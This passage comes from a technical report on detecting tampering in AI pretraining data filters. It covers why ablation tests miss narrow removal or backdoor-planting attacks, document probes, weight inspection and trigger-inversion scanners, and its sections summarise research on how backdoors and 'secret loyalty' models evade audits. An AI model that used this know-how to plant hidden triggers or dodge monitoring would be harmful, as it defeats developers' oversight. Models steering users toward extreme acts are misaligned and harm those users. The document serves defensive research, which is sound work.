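Developers already accept that small changes are not worth an ablation of their own. Three of the older filtering rules that Penedo and colleagues tested for FineWeb each removed less than 0.5% of the tokens. These rules targeted placeholder text, mentions of JavaScript, and cookie and terms-of-use notices. The team tested them in combination with other rules but did not train models to test each one individually. This was a sensible use of computing time, since rules that removed 2.8% and 4.3% of the tokens had given only a small boost. But a change of 0.5% is more than 300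 times the size of the removal case.

### Documents the test model never sees

The ablation model will not have trained on most of the tampered data, although the calculation so far assumes that it did. A run on 28 billion tokens drawn at random from the running example's trillion uses 2.8% of the data, so it should include about 7 of the 250 planted documents. Souly and colleagues could not plant their backdoor with 100 documents. The ablation model would therefore almost certainly have no backdoor, and even a tester who knew the trigger would find nothing.

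Even a run of 350 billion tokens, the length developers use to confirm important decisions, would include only about 88 planted documents. If the corpus had 15 trillion tokens, like FineWeb, a 28-billion-token run would include an average of 0.47 planted documents, and about 63% of such runs would include none. The test described in *Ultra-FineWeb*, which needs less compute and trains on about 3 billion tokens of candidate data, would include fewer than one on average, even with the smaller corpus.

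In the removal case, sampling also means that a model using the honest filter would be trained on only about 420 of the 15,000 documents on the targeted subject. It might learn too little from them to answer half the questions correctly. The altered filter would then lower the score by less, so the 0.03 points is better read as an upper estimate.

### Rare facts and small models

A small model may not learn a subject even if it sees every document on it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and asked models for details such as a person's birth city. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model remembered almost nothing until the biographies made up about 30% of the training text. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the model still scored near zero after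 seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall error most by using its capacity for common patterns in web text, and storing a rare fact is worthwhile only once the fact appears often enough. The required frequency falls as models grow.

In this account, learning depends on how often each fact appears, so their shares of 20% or 30% can be compared with a class that makes up 0.0015% of the data. Their figures imply about 100 tokens per biography, so at the 30% threshold each biography appeared about once every 107 million tokens in the 70-million-parameter model's training data. For a fact to appear that often in the running example's trillion tokens, about 9,400 of the 15,000 documents would have to state it. For their 410-million-parameter model, the same calculation gives between 2,300 and 3,100 documents.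 A typical ablation model is larger and would need fewer. Real facts are also easier to learn than random birth cities, because they fit with other things the model has learned. Still, a fact found in only a few dozen of the documents would probably have no detectable effect on an ablation model.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found a similar pattern by a different route. They analysed a simplified model that has room for N features and learns a mixture of tasks. It keeps the N features with the greatest utility, defined as

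u = π × λ,

where π is how often the task appears and λ is how much the feature contributes to it. Rare tasks lose out unless N is large. In training experiments, small models did pick up something each time a rare task appeared, but updates for common tasks erased it before the next appearance. The team then inserted new tasks into the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

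A survey of existing models agrees. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For the 16 models they used to fit a formula, the quality q of the references rose with the number of parameters P and the amount of published work on the topic S:

q = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

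where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula explains about 60% of the variation. Because of the curve's shape, the effect of changing S is proportional to q(1 − q). A model with a quality of 0.05 is therefore only about a fifth as sensitive to the amount of text on a topic as a model with a quality of 0.5. One 8-billion-parameter model in the study scored 0.054. Recalling a reference exactly is much harder than answering a multiple-choice question, so this doesn't mean that ablation models know nothing, but it does suggest why removing a rare subject may not lower their scores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that points the same way: within one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size.

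The final model could lose much more than the ablation model, because the effect of filtering can grow with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models whose sizes spanned two orders of magnitude, and found that the effect was greater in larger models. With the most effective version of the filter, the largest models would need 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered model.

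Simple backdoors are an exception. Souly and colleagues planted theirs as easily in small models as in large ones, so the size of the ablation model is probably not the obstacle in the admission case.

### A fault that someone has aimed

These calculations apply to both accidents and tampering, but a passed test means something different in each case. An accidental fault arises independently of what the benchmarks cover. A bug that mangled tables, for example, would damage documents on many subjects, including some that the benchmarks cover. The more damage the fault did, the more likely it would be to show in the scores.

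Standard benchmark questions are public, so someone who tampers with a filter can check them when choosing a target. If no question depends on the chosen class, every question with a nonzero d_i has a weight of zero, and ΔA is zero. More questions of the same kind, more training runs and larger test models would only make the estimate of zero more precise. Such a class is easy to find because most narrow subjects have no benchmark questions. A backdoor requires no search, since ordinary questions do not contain the trigger.

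Bayes' rule shows how little evidence a pass then gives against tampering. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the filter has a broad fault large enough to lower the average by 1.6 points. A filter with that fault would pass the ablation 20% of the time and a sound filter 95% of the time, so a pass reduces the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.2%. Now suppose the 1% is instead the chance of the removal tampering in the running example. The tampered filter would pass 94.96% of the time, so the chance of tampering after a pass is still 1%.

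Developers also discard filters that do badly in ablations, so any tampered filter that reaches full-scale training has already passed this test. Either whoever tampered with it took care to pass, or the target was narrow enough that they did not need to.

### Whether finer measurement would help

Adding more benchmarks reduces noise, but it dilutes the effect of the tampering even more unless the new questions concern the targeted subject. The minimum detectable effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions, while the drop in the average score shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Doubling the test to 16,000 questions, with the same ten on the removed subject, lowers the minimum detectable effect to 1.1 points and the drop to 0.016 points. The minimum detectable effect is then 71 times the drop, up from 50 times before.

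Looking at separate scores is better because it undoes some of the averaging. The table shows the same ten questions in progressively smaller groups.

| Score examined | Questions | On the removed subject | Expected drop (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 8,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| One benchmark | 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| One section of a benchmark | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 14 |
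| The ten questions alone | 10 | 10 | 25 | about 59 |
| A test written for the subject | 55 | 55 | 25 | 25 |

The drop gets closer to the minimum detectable effect at each step but reaches it only in the last row, which includes newly written questions, because splitting up an existing test does not add questions.

Examining many scores also produces false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester who checks 1,000 subjects should expect 50 apparent drops even if nobody has tampered with the filter. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, applied one of the standard corrections for this to nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant, including one of 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so a paired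 comparison might have confirmed some of these gaps.

A simple correction for 1,000 subjects divides the 5% by 1,000. Each subject then needs about 168 questions instead of 55, or about 168,000 in all. That is still far fewer than 20 million, and a language model could write them. Heineman and colleagues already include a machine-written benchmark in their study. A broad test like this might be worth building for large models. It would still miss any subject that wasn't on the list, and a small ablation model might know too little about most of the subjects for the test to detect a removal.

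Measuring loss separately on many kinds of text avoids the need for questions. *Paloma* (2023) is a collection of English text and code divided into 546 domains using existing labels, such as a document's source. Penedo and colleagues tested their models on it and found differences that their benchmark average had hidden. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which did better on benchmarks, was also better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. But the model trained on plain FineWeb was better at predicting general web pages and posts from Reddit and 4chan. Measuring loss by domain can therefore reveal a broad shift in what a filter keeps.

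Averaging loss over a domain still dilutes the effect of removing a narrow class of text. If text on the removed subject makes up 1% of a domain, the domain's loss rises by only 1% of the rise on that text. Measuring loss also doesn't overcome the limits of small models, since Gu and colleagues saw the same abrupt thresholds in loss as in accuracy.

The mathematics of training leads to the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues, in their study of small training runs, consider a single training step at a very low learning rate. The resulting change in loss on the validation text is approximately

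Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ_train,

where η is the learning rate and the two gradients are the directions in which the model would have to change to raise its loss on the validation text and on the training data. The step helps to the extent that the directions agree. Documents on a subject that the validation text never mentions contribute little to that agreement, so removing them changes little. The close match that they found between small and large models' rankings of 23 datasets, a rank correlation above 0.95, was for average loss on one broad collection of text.

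### What an ablation run can rule out

Ablations remain a good test for broad damage. Leaving aside the noise between runs, an 8,000-question test would miss a true drop of 2.2 points in the average only about one time in 40. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a model for extracting and cleaning web text, gives a recent example of a clear broad difference. It compares five 400-million-parameter models trained on its own data with five trained on a competing dataset. The average scores were 15.4 and 14.2 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in each group, and every model in the first group outscored every model in the second.

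A pass therefore makes it unlikely that a filter has started discarding good text or admitting bad text on a large scale. A carelessly altered filter would probably fail if its mistakes spread far enough beyond its target to cause a 25-point loss of accuracy on about 500 of the 8,000 questions, which would lower the average by 1.6 points.

The limit is looser when measured in documents. A filter can discard millions of documents and barely move the average, as O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter did, as long as the model can learn what the benchmarks test from the rest.

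## Testing the filter with documents on suspected targets

An investigator who suspects that a filter drops documents on some subject can run the filter on a few such documents and check their scores. This requires no model training, so the result doesn't depend on whether a small model could have learned the subject or how many of the documents it saw. An ordinary filter also gives the same document the same score every time, so the only source of chance is the choice of documents.

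Scoring also takes little compute. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared filters in *Organize the Web* by training models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, one such run takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Scoring 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which has 110 million parameters, takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁶, or roughly 8,000 times fewer. For its dataset *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI ran a classifier with 500 million parameters over 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 documents take 23 minutes on one GPU.

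### Choosing subjects and documents

Testing can start with a list of subjects that an adversary would care about. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers, so the list might include politicians, parties, territorial disputes and widely used software. It might also include companies, since they have rivals. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on planted comments that favoured one company in a pair, such as Boeing and Airbus or Pfizer and Moderna.

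Guesses about motive will miss some targets, so the investigator should also test a broad grid of subjects, sources and languages. Parts of such a grid already exist. Wettig and colleagues sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, which gives 576 combinations. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives every document a subject code with up to three levels, for example science, mathematics and algebra. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measures how many mentions of named entities each filter removes. Adding lists of people, places and organisations would extend the grid much further. The language axis should include dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025), for example, tests 16 filters on African American Language from web pages, social media posts, song lyrics and dialogues.

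Most of these categories are too broad to use alone. In the running example's removal case, the target is 20,000 documents out of 10 billion. If a grid divided the 10 billion into 10,000 equal cells, each cell would hold a million documents, and the target would make up 2% of its cell. Ten documents drawn at random from that cell would include at least one on the target only 18% of the time, and even then nobody would notice the loss of a single document.

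The entries therefore need to be about as narrow as the tampering, such as a particular drug or politician instead of "health" or "politics". If each entry covers 20,000 documents, covering all 10 billion would take 500,000 entries. Testing ten documents per entry would take 5 million filter calls, or about 19 GPU-hours at Essential AI's rate. Naming half a million subjects and finding documents on each would be harder.

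The documents should be real pages from the raw crawl, because pages in a filtered dataset have already passed a filter. They should also go through the whole pipeline. Graf and colleagues simulated this for web pages carrying planted comments, using the filters from Dolma 3, the dataset behind *Olmo 3*. About 29% of the pages passed the simple rules, 40% of those passed the language checks, and 47% of the pages still left passed the quality filter, which has a different threshold for each topic. An investigator who ran only the quality classifier would miss a change to the rules or to one topic's threshold. Recording which step removes each page also shows which component to examine.

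### How many documents each subject needs

Suppose the honest filter keeps a share p of the documents on a subject. The chance that it drops all n documents in an independent sample is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the removal case, the honest filter keeps each document with probability p = 0.75, so it would drop all ten documents on a subject with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Testing 10,000 such subjects takes 100,000 filter calls, and the expected number of false alarms is about 0.01. With five documents per subject, the probability rises to 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand, and the investigator should expect about ten false alarms.

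Ten false alarms are easy to recheck. The investigator can start with five documents per subject and, if the filter removes all five, test ten new ones on that subject. This takes about 50,100 calls instead of 100,000 and still leaves almost no false alarms.

The figures get much worse when the honest filter keeps less of a subject.

| Share the honest filter keeps | False alarms in 10,000 subjects, 5 documents each | False alarms in 10,000 subjects, 10 documents each | Documents needed for a one-in-a-million chance |
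|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 50% | 313 | 10 | 20 |
| 30% | 1,681 | 282 | 39 |
| 10% | 5,905 | 3,487 | 132 |
| 1% | 9,510 | 9,044 | 1,375 |

The lower rows are probably closer to normal. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, grouped by how each site's creators described themselves. When only the top-scoring 10% of pages were kept, three quality filters kept a larger share of news and media pages than of any other topic, but that share was only 27–32%. The share can be higher for narrower groups, and one filter kept 43% of pages from sites whose creators called themselves game developers. Still, a subject with an honest share of 75% is unusual under a filter this strict.

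An average subject, of which the honest filter keeps 10%, needs 132 documents. For 10,000 subjects, that comes to 1.3 million calls, or about five GPU-hours, which is still little compute. Subjects at the bottom of the table are harder to test. If the honest filter keeps only 1% of a subject's documents, though, removal tampering would have little left to remove.

The calculation also assumes that the documents are independent, but ten pages from one website share a layout and style, so the filter may treat them alike. If it does, the chance of losing all ten is 25%, not one in a million. Taking one page per site, in several formats, avoids most of this problem.

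A rule that requires every document to fail is also too strict to reliably catch a tampered filter that works imperfectly. If the altered filter still keeps 20% of the targeted documents, it will drop all ten test documents only 11% of the time. Flagging a subject whenever the filter keeps two or fewer of the ten raises the chance of detection to 68%. If an untampered filter keeps 75% of the documents on each subject, this looser rule falsely flags about four subjects in 10,000.

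### Deciding what to expect

All of this depends on knowing the honest share, and even untampered filters can flag text about a subject at very strange rates. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers use to remove harmful text. Using Common Crawl sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, it compared how often each filter flagged mentions of different groups of people. One filter, a list of sexual vocabulary, flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. A toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences, and another classifier flagged 0.4%.

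The untampered word list would have rejected all ten probe sentences from that group 93% of the time. The rates are inflated because the sample contained only flagged sentences, but the differences between filters are real. A subject that loses all its documents therefore needs a closer look, and an investigator can't assume that an untampered filter would have kept the same share of documents on that subject as on others.

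Testers can estimate the share of documents an untampered filter would keep by testing documents about similar subjects in the same format. If a filter keeps 70% of news articles about each of five car makers and none about a sixth, the difference needs an explanation. A trusted reference filter can also provide an estimate.

A more precise test changes only the company name. Graf and colleagues did this with trained models, comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two passages that were identical except for the names of two rival companies. An investigator can test a filter the same way by taking a real page about one company, substituting the other's name and scoring both versions. The two scores should be nearly the same. This method removes differences in style and length, but the substitution may introduce obvious falsehoods, and the test might miss a filter that reacts to a company's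 products or executives rather than its name.

### Testing for admission

Tampering that makes a filter admit documents it should drop can be detected by testing the filter on such documents. If the untampered filter keeps 10% of them, the chance that it keeps six out of six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Low keep rates, which make wrongful removal hard to detect, therefore make wrongful admission easier to detect.

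Banerjee and Aarne recommend a version of this called canary testing, in which developers plant known malicious documents and check that the filter catches them. This test would reveal if someone had replaced the filter with a generally worse one. But a filter altered to admit one narrow class of documents would still catch every canary outside that class. The bad documents therefore have to cover the grid too, with poor pages on each subject and from each source.

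The test documents also have to be low-quality throughout. Graf and colleagues inserted short planted comments, averaging 37.5 words, into ordinary pages. These pages passed the filter about as often as they did with their original comments, presumably because the filter evaluated the whole page. If an untampered filter keeps 47% of such pages, it will keep all six test pages on a subject about 1% of the time, giving about 109 false alarms in 10,000 subjects.

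Even a well-chosen set of low-quality test pages may not resemble the documents that the tampering is meant to admit. The running example has only 250 such documents, and the altered filter might identify them by wording that appears nowhere else. It would then correctly reject other low-quality pages on the same subject, and the test would miss the tampering.

### How narrow a planted effect can be

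Experiments on chat models suggest that tampering aimed at one subject can have very little effect on neighbouring subjects, so a coarse grid might miss it.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 examples. They replaced 1% of these with examples that taught it to be negative about a chosen topic. They gave the model about 200 instructions on each of ten topics, including the chosen one, and had ChatGPT judge the tone of the answers. The table shows the percentage of negative answers from the clean model and from the altered one.

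| Target | On the target | On the most similar topic tested | On another related topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.0 → 72.0 | DeepMind: 6.2 → 11.5 | Google: 1.4 → 2.4 |
| Joe Biden | 0.0 → 44.5 | Kamala Harris: 0.0 → 1.5 | Donald Trump: 35.5 → 36.0 |
| Abortion | 10.0 → 32.0 | Euthanasia: 7.3 → 10.2 | Gun control: 5.2 → 4.7 |

The rise for Google is about two extra negative answers in 200, which could easily be due to chance. The rise for DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An investigator who tested either company instead of OpenAI would probably have passed the model. Ten questions about OpenAI would have produced around seven negative answers. Ratings of the model's answers to general instructions barely changed (5.1 to 5.0 out of 10).

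Lamerton and Roger found an even narrower effect in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They fine-tuned models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views, but only where this would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations designed to trigger the behaviour, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

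Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard ways of questioning the models. None revealed the loyalty unless the questioner knew which politician to ask about. Questioners who knew the name, but not the kind of user that triggered the behaviour, succeeded at most 17% of the time. Lamerton and Roger conclude that searching even a moderately broad list of politicians and circumstances would be impractical, since each combination might need 20 long automated conversations. Testing a filter requires only a score for each document, so the same kind of search can be feasible there.

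The training data affected how narrow the effect was. The main models had also seen examples in which they should refuse, including conversations about other politicians. A version trained without these examples misbehaved in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the target. The automated judge tended to overcount, so the true figure may be nearer 13. Probes on related subjects may therefore catch careless tampering, but they are a poor defence against someone who has worked to limit its effect to the target.

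Nobody seems to have measured the same thing in a data filter, and the filter's design probably matters. Someone who altered only the regression in FineWeb-Edu's classifier would struggle to drop pages about OpenAI without also lowering the scores of pages about DeepMind, because the pages have similar embeddings. Tampering could target a single name in a fastText filter, which works from words, or in a filter whose embedding model had been altered.

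### Tampering that probes can miss

The test's most basic failure is missing a target that is not on the list. A longer list helps, and there is enough computing time to test a great many entries, but some subjects and sources have too few documents to test. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 website names with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million with fewer. If the honest filter keeps 75% of pages from a site with only three, it will drop all three about once in 64 tries, so losing every page from one such site is weak evidence of tampering. The investigator can pool small sites that have something in common, such as an owner or a political position, but has to guess the right grouping.

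An adversary may also know the test documents. Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to keep their filters confidential, so that outsiders can't adjust planted text until it passes. But many filters are public, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run them. Confidentiality also offers little protection against an insider, who is well placed to alter a filter and may know how colleagues test it. If the test documents never change, an altered filter could treat them normally and still drop everything else on the subject.

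Drawing new documents from the crawl for every test largely prevents an attacker from exempting the test documents. The new documents belong to the class that the filter was altered to drop, so exempting them would defeat the tampering. The list of subjects is harder to protect, because someone who has seen it can choose a target that isn't on it. People outside the filter team should hold the list and add subjects at random before each test. Keeping the list secret stops outside readers from judging its quality, so developers can publish the broad grid and the results and withhold only the narrow entries.

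The filter under test must also be the one that processes the training data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could swap one filter for another, and recommend that every change be approved by several people and recorded in tamper-proof logs. Mixing the probes into the ordinary stream of documents gives further assurance, although it cannot rule out a swap after the last probe.

If real documents are scarce and an investigator has a language model write some, the filter can react to the way the text looks. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an experiment on planting hidden behaviour through training data, an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all the artificial texts as low quality. Similar texts would fail a removal test whether or not anyone had tampered with the filter. Those texts were built to influence a model, not to read like web pages, so more fluent probes might score higher. They might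 possibly score too high, as did some of the pages that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had rewritten in Wikipedia's style.

Synthetic probes are less likely to mislead when used in matched sets. If the same language model writes pages on the suspected subject and several similar ones, from the same instructions, any quirks in its style should affect them all. If the filter then treats the subjects very differently, the difference is worth checking against whatever real documents exist. The test gives no information if the filter rejects the whole set. It can also miss tampering that depends on a feature of real pages, such as a newspaper's standard footer, which the synthetic pages may lack.

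Tampering is hardest to detect when it depends on a phrase rather than a subject. If a phrase appears in 1% of the documents on a subject, ten probes have less than a 10% chance of including it. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that a phrase is also easier to plant. After fewer than 900 examples, one of their models responded to a fixed sentence every time, while loyalty to a politician took about 60,000 examples to reach 70%.

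To detect tampering that removes documents, the investigator can build slices of documents that contain a given name, slogan or technical term. The phrase that triggers removal has to appear in documents the adversary wants gone, so it is somewhere in the crawl. When the tampering admits planted documents, the trigger phrase could be one that occurs only in those documents. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ three-word phrases, and trying each once would take about 4 billion GPU-hours, so finding an unknown phrase of this kind requires inspecting the filter itself.

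## Inspecting the filter itself for hidden triggers

An investigator who has the filter's weights can look for a trigger without first guessing the subject or the phrase. In the simplest filters, they can list the effect of every word on the score. However, cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors, although few of the models in their proofs resemble a data filter.

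### Filters that an investigator can read

A fastText filter stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word and short phrase. It averages the vectors of everything in a document and applies a linear classifier to the average. With two classes, the quality score is

s(x) = σ((a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n) / n),

where n is the number of words and phrases in the document and σ again converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Each a_i is a single number for one word or phrase, which the investigator can calculate from its vector and the classifier's weights. Sorting these numbers shows which words and phrases do most to raise or lower a score.

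Because the filter averages the values of a document's words and phrases, a single planted phrase must have a conspicuously large value to change the score much. A document of 1,000 words contains about 2,000 words and two-word phrases. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 means raising the average by about 4.4, so a phrase that appears once must have a value of about 4.4 × 2,000, or 8,800. The average value in an ordinary document lies roughly between −5 and 5, so few common words can have values near that. If the change is spread over 100 words, each must have a value of only about 88, which is harder to pick out.

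FastText uses a formula to assign each phrase to one of a fixed number of slots, 2 million by default, and phrases in the same slot share a vector. The investigator can therefore check 2 million values instead of 10¹⁵ possible three-word phrases. An unusual value doesn't identify the phrase, since about 500 million possible three-word phrases share each slot. But any planted documents must be in the crawl, so the investigator can search the crawl for phrases assigned to that slot.

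Comparing the values with those in an earlier version of the filter is more sensitive, but retraining changes every value a little, so the investigator needs several clean versions to learn how much each one normally varies. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows the need for this baseline, using small language models instead of filters. Khilar measured how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning acted on each token in the vocabulary. The results for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflected the models' shared base model.

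Khilar then measured how many standard deviations each token's value lay above its average in clean models. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The scan failed when the attacker knew about it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for scoring highly on this measure, and the scan found the trigger in none of them, although their backdoors worked as well as before.

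A filter built on an embedding model is harder to read. FineWeb-Edu's regression gives a weight to each number in a document's embedding, and those numbers don't correspond to words. If someone has altered only the regression, the score of document x changes by

Δs(x) = Δw · e(x) + Δb,

where e(x) is the embedding and Δw and Δb are the changes to the regression's weights and constant. The investigator can sort documents by this number and read the ones at each end. A change inside the embedding model has no such simple summary. However, fitting the regression left that model unchanged, so the copy in use should match the published file exactly. Comparing checksums takes seconds and would reveal any later change, though not one already in the published file.

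### Searching for the trigger

When the weights can't be read directly, an investigator can work backwards from the filter's decisions. This is called trigger inversion. A well-known early example is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner for image classifiers, which Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. For each class t, it looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model f assign that class to any image x. In simplified form, it minimises

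Σ_x L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖₁,

where L is the penalty for any other answer, ‖δ‖₁ is the size of the change and λ sets how much size matters. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to one class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner flags the model.

A data filter has only two outcomes, keep and drop, so an investigator can't learn what is normal by comparing many classes and has to compare the filter with others instead. Triggers are also harder to search for in text than in images, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. PICCOLO, a scanner for text models, addresses this by representing an unknown word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which it adjusts gradually. It rarely recovers the exact trigger, so it then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words.

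*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, includes tests of PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. PICCOLO ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time. Many of the models were sentiment classifiers from 2021, which, like data filters, take in a text and output a label.

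A scanner this accurate might catch 82% of tampered filters and wrongly flag 18% of honest ones. If the chance of tampering was 1% before the scan, a flag would raise it to only about 4%.

False alarms are common because untampered models also rely on shortcuts. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examined a sentiment classifier with the trigger "Tell me seriously". A simple score for candidate triggers ranked the real one 1,892nd, behind ordinary words such as "beautifully". Inverting FineWeb-Edu's filter would probably turn up classroom vocabulary first.

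### Newer scanners

Recent scanners do better, but mostly on models that write text. BAIT, which Reese and colleagues also describe, searches for a backdoor's hidden response rather than its trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. It ranked backdoored models above clean ones 98% of the time, compared with 61% for older methods.

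Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack has a model generate text in the hope that it will reproduce planted training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the method flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and none of 13 clean ones.

Neither method works on a classifier that outputs only a score. They could still be used on the open model that labels documents for the filter, such as Llama or Mixtral, but even there a trigger defined by meaning is hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor.

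A detector's success on chat models is also weak evidence that it will work on classifiers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector that looks for changes in what a chatbot refuses to do, on six models with backdoors that changed a classification. BEAT failed because the backdoors' triggers had no effect on refusals.

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these scanners on a data filter. The small size of filters should help. Reese and colleagues found that analyzing weights directly works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, and a developer can realistically train many clean filters.

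### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners won't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest trainer who delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input to get any chosen answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. They define undetectability separately for investigators who can only submit inputs and see the answers (query access) and for those who can also read the weights (full access).

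Their backdoor for the query-access setting can be added to any model. The backdoored classifier checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Testing a filter on probe documents would therefore not reveal such a backdoor, but someone reading the filter's code might notice the signature check.

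The full-access result in the 2022 paper covers only two simple kinds of model. In that result, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Choudhary and colleagues prove full-access results for other models, as do Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

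| Result | Investigator's access | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Queries only | Any classifier |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Full | Random Fourier features; random ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Full | Any network whose developer scrambles it by a particular cryptographic method after training |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full, with unlimited computing power | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later layers |
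| Choudhary and colleagues | Full | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers |

Most of these models are unlike a data filter. The scrambling method that Kalavasis and colleagues rely on is far too slow for practical use. Unlike the other backdoors, the one in Bogdanov and colleagues' proof lets the trainer find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 full-access backdoors gives its owner no special power, because anyone can match or beat it without the key.

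In all these proofs the attacker controls the input, as in admission tampering. The proofs are less relevant to removal tampering, where other people wrote the documents and a probe on the right subject would still expose the tampering.

How the attacker changed the filter also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through its labels. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, an investigator with full access and as many examples can train another model to recognise it too. An attacker who can alter only a filter's labels therefore can't give it a cryptographically protected trigger, because the filter couldn't learn such a trigger from examples. This helps an investigator who already has examples of the trigger, but it doesn't provide a way to find the first example.

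### The 2026 result for image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues come closest to models in everyday use. Their method leaves a faint pattern in the weights of a trained image classifier's last layers and covers it with random noise. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as telling whether a set of random vectors came from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

In the second case, the vectors vary slightly more along a hidden direction v whose entries are mostly zero. This is the sparse PCA problem, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve it when the extra variation θ is small enough.

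Researchers tested three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, on nine combinations of model and dataset, with ten backdoored and ten clean models in each. A scanner's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags, so guessing should score about 0 and a perfect scanner 1. The mean advantage was 0.12, but this overstates the scanners' performance because it ignores the sign when a scanner flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. Counting those cases as negative gives a mean of about 0.05. One scanner, UNICORN, reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations.

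The backdoor also made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Choudhary and colleagues report a loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1. Vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, while the other two network types lost at least 5.9.

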